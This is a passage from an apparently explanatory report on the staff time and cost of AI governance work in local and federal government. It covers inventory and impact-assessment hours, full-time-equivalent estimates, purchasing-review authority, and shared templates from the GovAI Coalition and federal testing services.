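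| Impact assessments | 12 systems at 80 hours each | 960 |
| Repeat reviews | 12 systems at 20 hours each | 240 |
| Coordination | 20 departments at 21 hours each | 420 |
| Total | | 2,100 |

An employee who works 220 eight-hour days a year works 1,760 hours. If 260 of those go to staff meetings, training and administration, 1,500 are left for the task. The city needs 2,100 hours of work, or 1.4 full-time equivalents (2,100 ÷ 1,500). At Connecticut's average cost per post, that is about $243,000 a year.

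The estimate of eight hours for an inventory entry is roughly the time it would take to complete San Francisco's form at 20 minutes a question. The estimate of 80 hours for an assessment is much less certain. It might consist of 30 hours from the office that uses the system, 20 from someone who can test it, 10 from lawyers and privacy staff, 10 getting answers from the vendor and 10 from an independent reviewer. In San Diego, a surveillance review could take hundreds of hours, though that process also includes public meetings and council votes.

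The number of hours per assessment changes the result a lot:

| Hours per assessment | Total hours | Full-time equivalents | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,100 | 1.4 | About $243,000 |
| 160 | 3,060 | 2.0 | About $353,000 |
| 300 | 4,740 | 3.2 | About $548,000 |

Doubling the assessment hours would raise the staffing need by 46 percent, while doubling the hours per inventory entry would raise it by 23 percent. A city that wants a better estimate should therefore time its first two or three assessments before debating the inventory form.

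By the same formula, if the city reclassified six of its 12 high-risk systems as not high-risk, it would avoid 600 hours of assessments and repeat reviews, or 0.4 of a post.

The first year takes the most staff time. If the city bought nothing new in the second year and no system changed much, it would need no full assessments, and the total would fall to 1,140 hours, or about 0.8 of a post. Temporary staff are a sensible way to clear the initial backlog but a poor way to cover the remaining 0.8, because the inventory and the repeat reviews continue every year.

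The amount of coordination work depends on how many departments the central office has to contact, regardless of what they report. California's Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies and found six high-risk systems in use, so a formula based only on the number of systems would have predicted almost no work. The five full-time employees the department requested would have had about 7,500 productive hours a year, or 37 for each of the 204 agencies in the first survey, not counting the contractors it also wanted. That is well above the 21 hours assumed here, though the department may have asked for more than it needed.

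Under the formula, assessing Connecticut's 28 systems at 80 hours each would have taken 2,240 hours, or about one and a half people for a year. Most of the systems would need far less, since a tool like a spelling checker doesn't require two weeks of testing. At one hour each, all 28 assessments would have taken less than four working days. The "Yes" in every row could reflect either amount of work.

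An average of 1.4 people can also hide a shortage of particular skills. The 12 assessments need 240 hours from someone who can test software, or about 0.16 of a post, and 120 hours from lawyers and privacy staff. A city won't create a post for so little testing work, but it can train someone it already employs, share a specialist with other cities or pay a consultant. Each option needs either a small budget or a manager who will release the person.

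Spread over 20 departments, the inventory's 480 hours come to 24 hours each, or three working days a year, so it would be reasonable to assume in a fiscal note that existing staff could do it. The same assumption would be much riskier for the assessments, because a police or benefits department might have four or five of the 12 high-risk systems and would have to find 400 hours or more.

### What more staff can't fix

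Money pays for time, testing and specialist advice, but it doesn't by itself give a reviewer the power to demand an answer, delay a purchase or switch off a system. Some fairly well-resourced bodies have fallen short.

The Internal Revenue Service had a dedicated governance team in 2024, but its investigators still left contractors' tools out of the inventory. The US Transportation Department had asked for four posts to support its Chief AI Officer. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) describes a special committee that advises the officer on risk, and a database that tracks high-impact systems, waivers and plans for reducing risk. But the department posted no update after the April 2026 deadline for safeguards, though it may have done the work without publishing it.

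Biden's hiring drive was larger. Brookings reports that officials expected it to bring in about 250 AI specialists by summer 2024 and planned another 500 hires over the following year. The 2025 inventories still had large gaps, but they are weak evidence on whether staff matter, because the government began cutting its workforce before all 500 could be hired.

Losing funding can stop implementation. All 24 of the largest federal agencies published compliance plans in 2024. The next plans were due on 30 September 2025, and FedScoop could find neither a plan nor the required AI strategy for nine of those agencies. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown, which began on 1 October. Agencies can't publish much while staff are at home, but the plans were due before the shutdown, so it doesn't fully excuse the delay.

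Giving a team authority often costs less than adding staff. San José reviews every technology purchase, and Seattle requires every new request for AI technology to pass its security and privacy checks. Such rules cost almost nothing to write, and they give a small team leverage because departments must answer its questions before they can get a product. California's survey didn't give its technology department that leverage.

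A purchasing rule still needs reviewers, or requests pile up as they did in San Diego. The rule also misses AI that arrives without a new purchase. Seattle found that some of its existing products had gained AI features under licences it already paid for. Someone has to keep reading the vendors' update notices for every product with a software subscription.

### Sharing the work

Small organisations can avoid some costs by using documents others have written. The GovAI Coalition, as San José's network is now known, published its first materials in March 2024, about four months after it formed. These included templates for an AI policy and an incident response plan, a fact sheet for vendors to complete, a standard vendor agreement and a registry of AI products available to governments.

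The coalition grew quickly from a video call among about 50 agencies to more than 900 agencies by April 2026, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. The publication hosts the coalition's annual summit, so it isn't neutral about the coalition's value, but the growth suggests that many agencies wanted the help. In August 2025 the coalition reported that its members had written AI policies from the templates, submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts and shared more than 50 uses of AI.

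Templates probably save the most when an organisation is starting out. If writing a policy from scratch takes 200 hours and adapting one takes 50, an agency saves 150 hours once. The vendor fact sheet can save time on every assessment, because a company can give the same answers to many cities. In the example above, removing all ten hours of vendor follow-up from each assessment would save 120 hours a year, or less than a tenth of a post. Each city still has to do the slower work of testing the system on local data and learning how staff use its output.

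San Francisco belongs to the coalition but still has only a preliminary inventory. It lacked answers from its own departments, which the templates could not supply.

The coalition, whose templates help others manage without extra staff, has itself run largely on volunteers. Most of them have full-time government jobs, so their employers absorb the cost of their hours. In April 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. Jonathan Behnke, San Diego's chief information officer and a member of the coalition's board, said the change would let dedicated staff spend more time on the work, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit*. The Packard Foundation is paying for the transition, which the city expected to take about nine months.

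Federal agencies can share some testing. The General Services Administration launched a government-wide service in August 2025 that lets agencies test the main commercial AI models. If 20 agencies plan to use the same chatbot, one good test of its general weaknesses could replace 20. Each agency would still have to assess its own use, because the general test wouldn't show whether the chatbot is safe for a specific task such as writing patient records or sorting complaints.

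AI tools could reduce the hours further. About 500 Seattle employees tried Microsoft's Copilot Chat in autumn 2025 and estimated that it saved them an average of 2.5 hours a week, mostly on everyday office work. That is about 6 percent of a 40-hour week, and the same saving would cut the example city's need from 1.4 posts to about 1.3. Newer tools that can search thousands of contracts or draft a whole assessment may save far more.

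Another Seattle pilot, closer to governance work, used a tool called CivCheck to check building permit applications for problems before applicants submitted them. During the pilot, the city's first check took about half as many days on average, and the number of correction rounds fell by 35 percent. A similar tool could check inventory forms for blanks, compare them with contracts and flag cases where two offices described the same product differently. Central offices in New York State and the federal government did not make these checks.

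Using an AI tool to draft the answers is riskier, because it can write a plausible paragraph about a system's possible harms without any information on whether caseworkers follow the system's scores. A department could then complete the form in an afternoon without learning anything about its software. The example allows 30 hours for the office that uses the system, mostly to find out how caseworkers use the scores, and a hurried manager would be most tempted to cut those hours.
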